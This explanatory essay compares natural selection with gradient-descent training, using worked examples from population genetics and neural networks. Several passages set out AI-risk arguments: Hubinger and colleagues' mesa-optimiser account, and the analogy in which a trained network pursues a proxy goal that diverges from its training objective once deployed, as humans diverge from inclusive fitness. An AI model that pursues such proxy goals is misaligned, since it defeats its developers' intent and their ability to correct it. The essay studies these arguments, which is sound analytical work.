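# Evolution as an optimisation process, and what it implies for training AI systems

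## Natural selection and gradient descent as ways of optimising

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more or less common in a population because their bearers leave more or fewer offspring. Engineers train nearly all current AI systems by gradient descent, in which a computer measures how wrong a model's output is, adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the error slightly smaller, and repeats this a great many times. Both processes produce complicated working things, such as eyes and programs that can hold a conversation, whose inner parts nobody designed in advance. Evolution is also the only process known to have produced human intelligence. Writers on AI risk have therefore treated it as a precedent when predicting what AI systems will pursue and how suddenly their abilities will grow.

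### Variation, selection and drift

Imagine 1,000 mice living on dark volcanic rock, 900 of them pale and 100 dark. Owls hunt by sight and catch the pale ones more often. Suppose, for simplicity, that pups always have their mother's colour, and that dark mice leave on average 10% more offspring that survive to breed than pale mice do. The next generation then has 110 dark mice for every 900 pale ones, so the dark share has gone from 10% to 10.9%. The ratio of dark to pale grows by 10% each generation. Dark mice make up half the population after about 23 generations and 99% after a little over 70, although no individual mouse has changed colour.

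For this to happen, the mice have to differ, the difference has to pass from parent to pup, and it has to correlate with the number of surviving young. Biologists call an organism's expected contribution of offspring to the next generation its fitness, and usually measure it relative to others in the population. A selection pressure is the statistical association between a heritable trait and fitness in a given environment. On pale sand, the owls would exert the opposite pressure on these mice.

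The dark coats come from mutation, a chance change in the DNA that a parent passes on. Living on dark rock does not make a mutation for dark fur more likely to occur, but only affects what happens to the mutation afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose essays did much to start the comparison with AI, writes in *An Alien God* (2007) that nothing outside the population selects the helpful genes. A gene is only correlated with how often its carriers reproduce, and over a few million years that correlation has large effects.

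Luck also changes populations. A dark mouse may drown in a flood before it breeds, and a pale one may happen to have a large litter. When such accidents change how common a trait is, biologists call it random drift. Drift matters most when numbers are small, and every new mutation starts out in a single animal. If the number of surviving young varies randomly around the average (following a Poisson distribution, the usual textbook model), the line of a lone dark mutant with the 10% advantage above will die out about four times in five, so most mutations this useful are lost. In a small enough population, drift can also spread a mildly harmful trait to every member, so the presence of a trait does not prove that selection spread it.

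### Parameters, loss and gradient steps

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes on the result. The weights, with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters, and the largest models have trillions of them, according to Elmore's *AI is found, not designed*. Engineers specify an objective and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm finds the parameters' values, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

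The objective is usually a loss, a number that is larger the worse the network does on a set of examples. To see how training lowers the loss, suppose a model multiplies its input by a single parameter, *w*, and the only training example has the input 2 and the correct answer 6. If the loss is the squared error, it equals (2*w* − 6)². When *w* starts at 1, the model answers 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss there is −16, so raising *w* slightly lowers the loss. A gradient step multiplies the slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from *w*. With a learning rate of 0.05, *w* rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step raises *w* to 2.28 and lowers the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

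Real networks follow the same rule with a long list of parameters in place of one:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss, η is the learning rate, and ∇L, the gradient, is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. At each step, every parameter moves in the direction its slope indicates. To save computing, engineers estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, so the path downhill is noisy. Elmore describes the search as ending at a minimum, where a move in any direction worsens performance. In practice, developers usually stop a large training run earlier, when they reach the end of their planned data or computing time.

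### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Developers of language models (the systems behind chatbots) generally apply gradient descent in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next, so a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3 and a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69. Nobody has to label the correct answers, because the text supplies them, and every token provides a separate correction.

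In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model produces a complete answer or series of actions on a computer and receives a score, called the reward. There may be no correct answer for it to copy. The algorithm makes the steps the model took in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. Hubinger and colleagues describe the objective as generally the expected return, which is the total reward the model collects on average. The scores may come from people who compare answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), an optimist about AI points out that developers often add a penalty to RLHF that grows as the model's output departs from what the pretrained model would have produced. In both phases, the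 training objective is the loss or reward that the developers have set the process up to improve.

### What it means for a blind process to optimise

Natural selection and gradient descent have no intentions, but they are optimisers in the sense that they reliably move a system towards states that score higher on some measure. Genetic drift does not qualify, because it is as likely to decrease a neutral trait as to increase it. Water running downhill does, with lowness as the measure, and Yudkowsky compares the spread of genes to it. Selection and training deserve more attention than a river because they accumulate small gains into working structure that chance alone would almost never produce.

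Hubinger and colleagues use a stricter definition, reserving "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents. A bottle cap, in their example, has been optimised to keep water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. By the same test, a plant is a product of selection that carries out useful routines, whereas a person who weighs up plans is an optimiser. Learning algorithms also pass the test, since they search through parameter settings for ones that do well on an explicit objective. Natural selection fits less well, because no written objective exists in nature. LessWrong's entry on *adaptation executors* calls evolution "a historical-statistical macrofact" about which ancestors reproduced. Comparing the two processes therefore requires the broader sense of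 the word, which covers both.

"Wants", "tries" and "favours" are shorthand when applied to selection or to training. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), shows how to translate them. Selection "tried" thousands or millions of things in the sense that mutation and existing variation produced squirrels with many different preferences, and those with a compulsion to hoard nuts survived more winters. Taking the shorthand literally leads to wrong predictions. Yudkowsky's example in *An Alien God* is the old elephant that starves when its last set of teeth falls out. A well-meaning designer would have arranged a painless death, but selection did not, because an animal that is past breeding leaves the same number of offspring however it dies.

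Developers specify the loss before training starts, whereas biologists calculate fitness from observed outcomes or from a model that predicts them. Even the claim that selection increases fitness needs qualifying. The Price equation describes the effect of selection exactly, by relating the change in a trait to the trait's association with fitness.

### Two arguments from human evolution

Natural selection shaped humans according to their inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. Hardly anyone aims at this. People use contraception, and many decide to have no children. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Thou Art Godshatter*, points out that nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. People had desires for food, sex, status and company, which went along with reproduction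 in the conditions in which their ancestors lived, and they kept those desires when the conditions changed. By analogy, a network that gradient descent has shaped to score well on a training objective may come to pursue a proxy goal that merely went along with high scores during training. When the system is used in circumstances unlike those of its training, pursuing the proxy may no longer lead to high scores on the original objective.

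The other argument is about speed. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only a few million years ago, and in that time humans became far more capable than any other ape, which was very fast by earlier standards. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) calls it "intuitively compelling" to infer that AI systems will also begin to improve very rapidly at some point. Yudkowsky's version is that general intelligence may have a threshold, so that a mind becomes much more powerful once the last component is in place. His *Hard Takeoff* (2008) says that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" such a threshold, since the two lines have been apart long enough for a good deal of complex change.

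### How the comparison developed

Yudkowsky's two essays of November 2007 are about evolution and human motives, not the training of neural networks. The following year he used the history of human intelligence in a forecast about AI, during a public debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected more gradual change. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for the gradualist side in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). His reply to the argument from apes, which Ngo quotes at length, is that chimpanzee evolution was not primarily selecting for the ability to make technology or accumulate culture. Abilities that are not being optimised can jump when circumstances change. But AI developers will be working on usefulness all along, so he expects it to rise more smoothly.

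In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues gave the argument about goals the vocabulary that many researchers still use. Evolution is the "base optimiser", the human brain is a "mesa-optimiser" it produced, and the objectives of the two can differ. But in a footnote they describe the case of evolution as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Their paper relies mainly on other arguments. Objections to the speed argument continued, including Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The optimist in Davis's later *The Standard Analogy* complains that she has heard the same comparison for fifteen years, when she had hoped for evidence about AI.

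Yudkowsky and Soares went further in 2025. In the supplement to their book they write that the people who build modern AI are in the position of natural selection rather than of engineers, because they reward behaviour without knowing what inner structures produce it. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and campaigns for a pause in AI development, calls selection and gradient descent "basically the same process", on the ground that both climb towards better solutions by local steps. That is true at a high level of description, and both arguments need more than that. Whether humans' indifference to inclusive fitness is a warning about AI depends, for one thing, on how much detail the feedback carries in each case, and whether a jump in ability is likely depends on what the process was improving before the jump. The two processes can be compared on five features, each of which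 matters to one argument or both:

| Feature | Natural selection | Gradient-based training |
|---|---|---|
| What the process increases | The share of heritable variants whose carriers leave more offspring | The score on a loss or reward that developers chose |
| How it makes changes | Random mutation and reshuffling of genes, then unequal reproduction | A calculated adjustment to every parameter at each step |
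| What it builds | A genome, from which a body and a brain develop; the brain then learns during life | The parameters of the network that does the work |
| How far ahead it looks | A variant spreads or disappears on its effects so far | Each step follows the slope at the present settings, though developers can plan several stages ahead |
| Which unit it selects | Genes and organisms, and on some accounts groups | Parameter settings within one model; developers and customers also choose between whole models |

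## What natural selection increases and what it does not

Selection made the dark mice on the lava more common because they left more young than the pale ones. In general, selection raises the share of whichever heritable variants are currently outreproducing the others. The average fitness of the population can fall while this happens, so the mathematics does not support the broader claims that selection maximises fitness or that it necessarily improves the population.

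### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average trait into the part due to selection and the part due to everything else. The derivation starts with two numbers for each parent. The first, *z*, is the value of the trait, which could be antler length, or 1 for dark fur and 0 for pale. The second, *w*, is the parent's relative fitness, which is its number of offspring divided by the average number per parent. The average of *w* is therefore 1, and a parent with a *w* of 2 supplies twice the average share of the next generation.

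Offspring may differ from their parents, so let Δz be the average difference between a parent's offspring and the parent itself. The offspring of one parent then have an average trait of z + Δz, and they count towards the next generation's average in proportion to *w*. If E stands for the average over all parents, the average among the offspring is

E(w(z + Δz)) = E(wz) + E(w Δz)

Subtracting the parents' own average, E(z), gives the change from one generation to the next:

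change in average z = E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz)

Because E(w) is 1, E(z) equals E(w)E(z). And E(wz) − E(w)E(z) is the definition of the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The Price equation follows:

change in average z = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance is the selection term and E(w Δz) is the transmission term. For the 100 dark and 900 pale mice, the covariance is about 0.009, which raises the dark share from 10% to 10.9%. The transmission term is zero because every pup has its mother's colour. If one in ten of the dark mothers' pups were pale instead, 99 of every 1,010 pups would be dark, rather than 110, and the dark share would fall to 9.8%. Selection would favour dark fur as strongly as before, but the transmission term, at about −0.011, would outweigh the covariance.

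If *w* counts the offspring each parent happened to leave, the covariance includes luck as well as selection. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, removes the luck by averaging *w* over all possible futures, so that *w* matches the definition of fitness as an expected contribution.

The derivation does not depend on how mice or genes work. The equation is an identity, true of any population by definition, and it cannot be used to predict anything until someone supplies the fitnesses. The economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning football needs to know. He values the equation as a general definition of selection, and a comparison with AI training must also start with a definition.

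### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Forty years before Price, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher asked what selection does to fitness itself. Suppose we predict each individual's fitness by adding up an average effect for every gene it carries, choosing the effects that make the predictions fit best. Call the prediction *g*. The variance of *g* across the population is the genetic variance in fitness (strictly, the additive genetic variance). It is zero when *g* is the same for everyone, even if some individuals have more offspring through luck.

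Replacing *z* with *g* in the selection term gives cov(w, g). The part of fitness that the genes don't predict is uncorrelated with *g*, since otherwise a better prediction would be possible, so the term equals the covariance of *g* with itself, which is the variance of *g*. The part of the change in mean fitness that is due to selection therefore equals the genetic variance in fitness, which is Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Because a variance can't be negative, selection by itself never reduces mean fitness. According to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020), Fisher believed the result was comparable to the second law of thermodynamics.

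Fisher's phrase "due to selection" covers only part of the change in mean fitness. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) shows this with the product rule. Mean fitness depends on each gene's frequency multiplied by its average effect. Over a generation, the frequencies change and the effects may change too. Fisher attributed to selection only the change in mean fitness that comes from the new frequencies, with the effects held at their old values, and called everything else "deterioration of the environment".

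A gene's environment includes its carrier's competitors as well as physical conditions such as weather. The gene's effect on fitness changes when those competitors change, and selection is constantly changing them. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, recalls reviewers who objected that environments should improve as often as they decline. She answers that better competitors tend to spread and worse ones do not, so the competition facing any given genotype mostly gets tougher.

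Many biologists nevertheless took the theorem to mean that mean fitness always rises, and then rejected it when simple models showed mean fitness falling. Fisher had not claimed this. Ten pages after the theorem, in his book of 1930, he gave an equation for the total change, which Grafen revives:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

Here M is mean fitness, W is the genetic variance in fitness, D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and M/C is the effect of crowding, with C a constant. If D and M/C together exceed W, mean fitness falls. Frank recounts that in 1941 Fisher protested that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness, and wondered why his rival Sewall Wright kept connecting the theorem with it.

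### A population of helpers

A small example shows both parts of the change. Each individual in a large population has a basic fitness of 10, meaning ten offspring before crowding reduces their number. Some individuals are helpers, and helping lowers their own fitness by 1. Together, the helpers raise everyone's fitness, including their own, by 5 times the share of helpers in the population. Everyone mixes with everyone else, and offspring copy their parent.

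If half the population helps, everyone gains 2.5. A helper's fitness is 10 − 1 + 2.5 = 11.5, a non-helper's is 12.5, and the mean is 12. Helpers therefore supply 0.5 × 11.5 / 12 of the next generation, or 47.9%. The table separates the effect of this change in shares from the effect of the lost help:

| | Share of helpers | Helper's fitness | Non-helper's fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
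| Parents | 50% | 11.5 | 12.5 | 12 |
| New shares at the old fitness values | 47.9% | 11.5 | 12.5 | 12.02 |
| Offspring generation | 47.9% | 11.4 | 12.4 | 11.92 |

Selection alone adds about 0.02 to mean fitness, because the next generation contains more of the fitter type. Fisher's theorem gives the same figure. The variance in fitness is 0.25, which must be divided by the mean of 12 because these fitnesses are not relative, giving 0.0208. But the next generation also contains fewer helpers, so everyone receives about 0.10 less help, and mean fitness falls from 12 to about 11.92.

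Non-helpers are 1 ahead at every share of helpers, so the decline continues. Helpers drop below 1% of the population in under 50 generations, and mean fitness approaches 10. A population made up entirely of helpers would have had a mean of 14. (The outcome can be different if helpers live mostly among other helpers.)

Real organisms provide similar cases. Trees in a forest grow tall to avoid being shaded by other trees, but as Kokko points out, the extra wood brings the forest as a whole no more light. Plant breeders have raised crop yields by selecting for short plants instead. Kokko also describes a long-running experiment in which the bacterium *E. coli* has evolved in laboratory flasks for more than 70,000 generations. When researchers put evolved cells and their ancestors in the same flask, the evolved cells generally end up more numerous. But when each grows alone, the evolved population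 yields fewer cells than the ancestral one. The evolved cells are larger, so a lower count need not mean less living material, but it does mean that fitness in competition did not predict how many cells each strain would produce alone.

### Does selection maximise anything?

Biologists who study animal behaviour routinely assume that selection produces something close to the best available design. Many population geneticists, who model how gene frequencies change, believe it isn't useful to describe selection as optimising fitness, in any sense of the word. Grafen, who has spent much of his career trying to reconcile the two groups, calls the distance between them a gulf in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*.

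Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, argues that selection leads organisms to look as if their purpose were to maximise their fitness. He does not claim that they succeed, since mutation and drift constantly interfere, but the apparent purpose can be visible even when it isn't achieved. The assumption is useful in research. A biologist works out what an animal would do if it were maximising fitness, compares this with what it does, and treats a large discrepancy as a sign that the model has missed some part of the animal's biology. When relatives interact, the quantity that organisms appear to maximise is inclusive fitness, because a gene can also spread when its carriers help relatives who share it.

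The population geneticists' case rests on models in which mean fitness falls. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, identifies frequency dependence as one of two main causes. Under frequency dependence, a trait's success depends on how common various traits are, as in the helper population. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, considers it implausible that frequency-dependent selection maximises even a quantity closely related to mean fitness.

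The other cause is recombination, the reshuffling of parental genes in sexual reproduction. Suppose an organism has two genes, each with an old and a new version. Matching pairs (both old or both new) give a fitness of 10, and mismatched pairs give 8. A population that is half old-old and half new-new has a mean fitness of 10. If its members mate at random and each offspring takes either gene from either parent with equal probability, a quarter of the offspring will have mismatched pairs, and the mean will drop to 9.5. Selection had no effect in that generation, because all the parents were equally fit.

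Much of the argument is about two different quantities, the fitness of individuals and the mean fitness of the population. When helpers have almost disappeared from the helper population, a rare helper has a fitness of about 9 and everyone else has 10, so each non-helper is doing the best it can, given what the others do. John Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable when no rare alternative can do better against a population that has adopted it, and refusing to help is stable in this sense. Yet mean fitness is as low as it could be for any stable mixture of the two types in this example, and 4 below what it would be if everyone helped. It is therefore true of this population that individuals maximise their fitness, even though mean fitness is not maximised. Gardner makes the same point when he says that the belief the models refuted was that adaptation works for the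 good of the species.

The two sides also mean different things by "maximise". Mathematicians describe many processes by a quantity that can only move one way, such as the height of a ball as it rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Wright's image of a population climbing a landscape of mean fitness suggests that mean fitness is such a quantity. In *The formal darwinism project in outline*, Grafen denies that biologists mean this by fitness maximisation. He instead links the equations for changes in gene frequency to a description of an individual choosing among options, so a model in which mean fitness falls does not refute his proposal. Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, distinguishes four maximisation principles, some about populations and some about individual strategies, and argues that none entails any other.

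Fisher's theorem remains disputed even once its vocabulary is clear. Price proved it correct but was disappointed that it did not establish more. Several mathematicians have since doubted that a partial change has any biological meaning. Grafen replies that Darwin's argument requires some way to isolate selection's contribution, and that the critics have offered no alternative.

How often organisms get near the best design is also a factual question, and genetics can prevent them from doing so. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause severe disease. Where malaria is common, the fittest people carry one copy, but no population can consist only of them, because on average a quarter of the children of two carriers inherit two copies. Such obstacles may not last. For instance, a mutation that gave the same protection without the disease would spread. Van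 Cleve reviews work showing that if new mutations keep arising, but rarely enough for the population to settle in between, the states that can resist every new mutation are the ones in which individuals follow an evolutionarily stable strategy. But the necessary mutation has to occur first, and the stable strategy may still leave everybody worse off.

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch concludes that neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's project establishes a biologically significant principle of maximisation. He recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether a particular trait met those conditions. In *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017), he gives inclusive fitness a more modest role, as the standard for what counts as an improvement. This standard assumes that each individual's effects on others add up, but often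 they do not. For example, an animal that has just given an alarm call, and so shown a predator where it is, may benefit less from its neighbour's call. When mutants differ only slightly from the rest of the population, these complications become negligible, and selection favours mutations that raise their bearers' inclusive fitness. How far such improvements accumulate is then an empirical question. This seems the most defensible position, because it explains why organisms look designed without requiring any overall quantity to keep rising.

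### Good years and bad years

In a changeable climate, a type can do well one year and badly the next, so its average number of offspring may be a poor guide to its success. Numbers multiply from year to year, so long-run growth depends on the product of the yearly growth factors. A line that triples and then shrinks to a third of that size is back where it started, although the average of 3 and ⅓ is well above 1. The appropriate average is the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the growth factors over *n* years.

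In a hypothetical example, a desert plant's seeds can either germinate this year or lie dormant in the soil. In a wet year, each seed that germinates produces 4 new seeds, and in a dry year it produces none. Dormant seeds always survive. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and no cue available to the seed predicts which is coming.

| Seeds that germinate each year | Growth in a wet year | Growth in a dry year | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
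|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Half | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| One third | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.15 |

If every seed germinates, the line has the highest arithmetic average growth per year, but the first drought wipes it out. The line grows fastest in the long run if a third of the seeds germinate. Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means accepting lower average growth in exchange for less variation from year to year.

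The ordinary average does give the right answer if it is an average of relative fitness. Suppose that nearly all the plants germinate a third of their seeds, so that the population doubles in wet years and shrinks to two thirds in dry ones. A rare plant that germinates all its seeds has a relative fitness of 4/2 = 2 in a wet year and 0 in a dry year. Its average is 1, the same as everyone else's, so its apparent advantage disappears. If its type became common enough to raise the wet-year total, its average would drop below 1. Each seed that survives a drought counts for more because it is a larger share of a smaller population. Crewe, Gratwick and Grafen (2017), in *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, prove a much more general result of this kind. If fitness is measured relative to what is expected of an individual of that class (its age, sex or condition), selection acts only through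 the ordinary average over all the uncertainties.

### What "evolution's objective" can mean

Developers can normally evaluate a training objective for any model at any time. They can test two versions of a network from different weeks of a training run on the same examples and say which has the lower loss. Relative fitness does not allow this comparison across generations, because its average is 1 in every generation. Frank (2017) explains in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* that the changed state of the population exactly cancels whatever selection adds. To compare an organism with its remote ancestor, a biologist has to decide which population and surroundings to test them in, and the *E. coli* experiment shows that the choice can matter.

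In some cases, there can be no fixed score that selection always increases. Suppose type A spreads in a population of B, B in a population of C, and C in a population of A. Selection could then take the population from C to B to A and back to C indefinitely. A score that rose at each step would have to be higher when the population returned to C than when it started there, but a fixed score would be the same both times.

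In training, a gradient step that is too large may also overshoot and raise the loss, but a smaller learning rate fixes this. Slower selection would not stop mean fitness from falling in the helpers' population. For each percentage point that helpers lose, selection adds 0.01 to mean fitness and the loss of help removes 0.05, however many generations the change takes. This happens because fitness values depend on who is in the population, whereas a loss defined on fixed examples stays the same function while the parameters change. Training a system by having it play against copies of itself is closer to natural selection in this respect, since its opponents change along with it.

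Selection also acts only on differences between variants that exist. The population whose mean fell towards 10 did not move towards the all-helper state, with its mean of 14, because no individual could gain by moving in that direction. If "evolution's objective" means anything definite in the human case, it is therefore best understood as Birch's standard for improvement, which is higher inclusive fitness than the alternatives present at the time, under the conditions of that time. Some writers deny that even this is a target.

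## How mutation and selection differ from gradient updates

Selection can test up to 1,000 different genomes in one generation of 1,000 mice, while a gradient step evaluates a single set of parameters and calculates how to change each parameter. The same equation can describe both updates, but a gradient step provides far more information about each parameter than a generation does about each gene.

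### One generation and one gradient step

Mutation and, in sexual species, recombination produce variants whether or not they help. Each animal then leaves some number of surviving young, which is a single score for all its traits. A mouse with slightly better kidneys and slightly worse eyesight than its neighbours may leave an average number, and that number doesn't separate the two effects.

Only averaging separates the kidney gene's effect on fitness from the effects of other genes. Over generations, recombination puts the gene into many bodies, some with good eyesight and some with bad, and its carriers do slightly better on average. This averaging requires many carriers. If parents leave one surviving offspring each on average, with the random variation described earlier, the standard deviation in offspring number is also 1. The average over 10,000 carriers is then uncertain by about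 1%, which is as large as the whole effect of a gene that raises fitness by 1%.

Gradient descent assigns credit by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the loss. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *a* to get *h*, then multiplies *h* by *b* to get its output. The input is 2, the correct answer is 6, *a* is 1 and *b* is 2. So *h* is 2, the output is 4 and the loss, measured as squared error, is 4. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (4 − 6) = −4. A small increase in *b* raises the output by *h* = 2 times as much, so the slope for *b* is −4 × 2 = −8. A small increase in *a* is doubled by the input and doubled again by *b*, so the slope for *a* is −4 × 2 × 2 = −16. With a learning rate of 0.01, *a* rises to 1.16 and *b* to 2.08, and the loss falls to about 1.38.

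Both slopes were calculated using the same −4. In a deep network, the slope calculations for different parameters share far more of their intermediate results, so the backward calculation typically takes only about twice as much arithmetic as running the network forwards, however many parameters there are. Finding the slopes by experiment would require changing each parameter slightly and running the network again, which takes a million extra runs for a million parameters. But backpropagation requires a known formula, with usable slopes, for every step between the parameters and the loss. No such formula links a mouse's DNA to the number of its pups that survive, because the steps in between involve things like owls and weather.

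### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits both kinds of update into one equation:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is a list of either the average trait values in a population or the parameters of one network, and Δθ is the change in those values. The force, f, is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or parameter. The metric, M, is a table of numbers that converts those slopes into changes in θ. The bias, b, is systematic change that does not come from the current force, and the noise, ξ, is random change that averages zero.

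The derivation starts from the Price equation, whose selection term is the covariance between fitness and a trait. This covariance equals the trait's variance, M, multiplied by the slope, f, of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait. The transmission term becomes b. When a tenth of the mice are dark, the variance of fur colour is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Dark fur adds about 0.099 to relative fitness, and the product is 0.009, the same rise in the dark share as before. If the variants cluster ever more tightly around their average, the slope becomes the gradient at a single point. The equation then describes one network, with another quantity replacing the population's variance.

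Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It moves the parameter in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. A parameter whose gradient is always 10 therefore moves about as far as one whose gradient is always 0.01. Plain gradient descent would move the first parameter 1,000 times as far as the second.

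| Term | Natural selection | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force, f | Slope of relative fitness on each trait across the population | Downhill slope of the loss at the present settings | The same |
| Metric, M | Variances and covariances of the traits | One learning rate for all parameters | A step size for each parameter, smaller where recent gradients were large or erratic |
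| Bias, b | Systematic differences between parents and offspring | None | Momentum from earlier gradients |
| Noise, ξ | Drift | Sampling error, if each step uses a random batch of examples | The same |

In biology, M depends on the variation that happens to exist. If the population contains no dark mice, the variance is zero and the owls change nothing, however useful dark fur would be. Selection also uses up variation. When half of the mice are dark, the dark share rises by 2.4 percentage points in a generation, but when 99% are dark it rises by less than 0.1. And traits that vary together move together. If the same genes lengthen an animal's legs and its arms, selection for longer legs will lengthen the arms too, even if arm length has no effect on survival. In plain gradient descent, a parameter with a slope of zero stays where it is, and training does not use up the learning rate. (The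 contrast is weaker for behaviour, because many of a network's behaviours depend on the same parameters, so a step that improves one can alter others.)

Frank describes the law as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". A program that added random numbers to a network's parameters would also fit the equation, with its whole effect in ξ, but the network would learn nothing. The equation therefore supports Elmore's view of the two processes only as a claim about the form of the update. It does not imply that the two will produce similar minds. Whether they do depends on what the force measures, which changes the metric allows, and how genes or parameters produce behaviour. The equation specifies none of these.

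### Random directions and calculated slopes

Suppose we changed every parameter of a network at random. The cosine of the angle between this change and the gradient would typically be about 1/√*d* in size, where *d* is the number of parameters. A small random step therefore typically changes the loss by about 1/√*d* as much as an equally long step straight downhill, which is a thousandth as much for a million parameters and a millionth for a trillion. The random step is also as likely to raise the loss as to lower it.

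Averaging more random trials improves an estimate of the gradient only slowly. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) calculates the error from averaging *N* random directions, each weighted by its effect on the score. If the score changes linearly nearby, the expected squared error is (*d* + 1)/*N* times the squared length of the true gradient, where *d* is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, it takes about a million directions to bring the error down to the size of the gradient itself. Backpropagation gets the exact gradient for a batch of examples with about as much computation as three forward runs.

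A biological mutation usually alters only one place in the genome, and a large population tests many mutations in parallel, so the formula does not measure how fast animals evolve. It does show why a process that gets one score per trial needs so many trials when there are many variables to adjust.

### How chance limits selection

The lone dark mutant with a 10% advantage had about a one in five chance of founding a lasting line. For small advantages, the chance is roughly twice the advantage, so a mutation that raises fitness by 1% has about a 2% chance of spreading. If it does spread, it takes about 1,400 generations to go from one individual in 10,000 to 99% of the population.

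Biologists measure the strength of drift by the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. Selection hardly matters for mutations whose effect on fitness is much smaller than one divided by this number. Suppose the effective population size is 10,000, so that one divided by it is 0.01%, and each individual carries one copy of the gene. A new mutation with no effect on fitness then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eventually replacing all the alternatives. A 0.001% advantage raises this chance by only about 10%, and an equal disadvantage lowers it by about 10%. A 1% advantage raises it about 200-fold.

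In training, the noise from random batches can likewise hide a weak slope at any one step. But each new batch gives another estimate of the slope, so small, consistent effects can add up over thousands of steps. By contrast, a lost mutation has to arise again before selection can act on it.

### Information per generation

Another way to compare the processes is by how many bits of information each can add, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In a species that reproduces asexually, if half of the offspring survive to breed, selection can add at most about one bit per generation, because it halves the range of candidates. If one in sixteen survives, the limit is four bits. In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that along the line leading to higher animals, selection had added about 0.3 bits per generation, or some 100 million bits since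 the Cambrian period began.

Recombination can greatly raise the limit. The physicist David MacKay showed this in a 2003 textbook, using a model in which *G* places in the genome each add equally to fitness. Reshuffling the parents' genes typically makes siblings differ by around √*G* in how many good variants they carry, so removing the worse half in each generation raises the average by a number on the order of √*G*. With 100 million places, √*G* is 10,000. This is an idealised maximum, since real genes interact and many deaths have nothing to do with genes. Estimates of the limit therefore run from less than one bit to thousands, depending mainly on assumptions about sex and how the effects of genes combine.

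In pretraining, the loss on a token measures information. A token given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats, which is one bit. A batch of a million tokens can therefore supply on the order of a million bits in one step, although much of this is unpredictable detail that doesn't help with later predictions. In reinforcement learning, if an automatic check only passes or fails an answer, each attempt supplies at most one bit, even if the answer took thousands of steps to write. The reward is like a mouse's number of pups, a single result for a long series of actions. Backpropagation still uses this result to calculate a separate adjustment for every parameter, based on how each one affected the probability of the steps taken, but it can't determine which steps deserved the credit.

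### Mutation as noisy gradient descent

Some training methods use random mutation instead of backpropagation. One of the simplest needs only a single network, not a population. It adds a small random number to every parameter, keeps the change if the loss does not rise, and otherwise restores the old values. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove that this procedure becomes gradient descent with added noise as the mutations get smaller. The average over many runs follows the gradient, but the step length does not depend on how steep the slope is. Another version, which also uses a single network, sometimes accepts changes that raise the loss, with a probability that falls as the increase gets larger. Its average matches plain gradient descent.

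To check the result, Whitelam and colleagues trained a network with 90 parameters and a deeper one with 7,489 to reproduce a sine curve. Individual runs fluctuated, but the parameters averaged over 1,000 runs of the small network and 100 runs of the large one came close to those that gradient descent produced.

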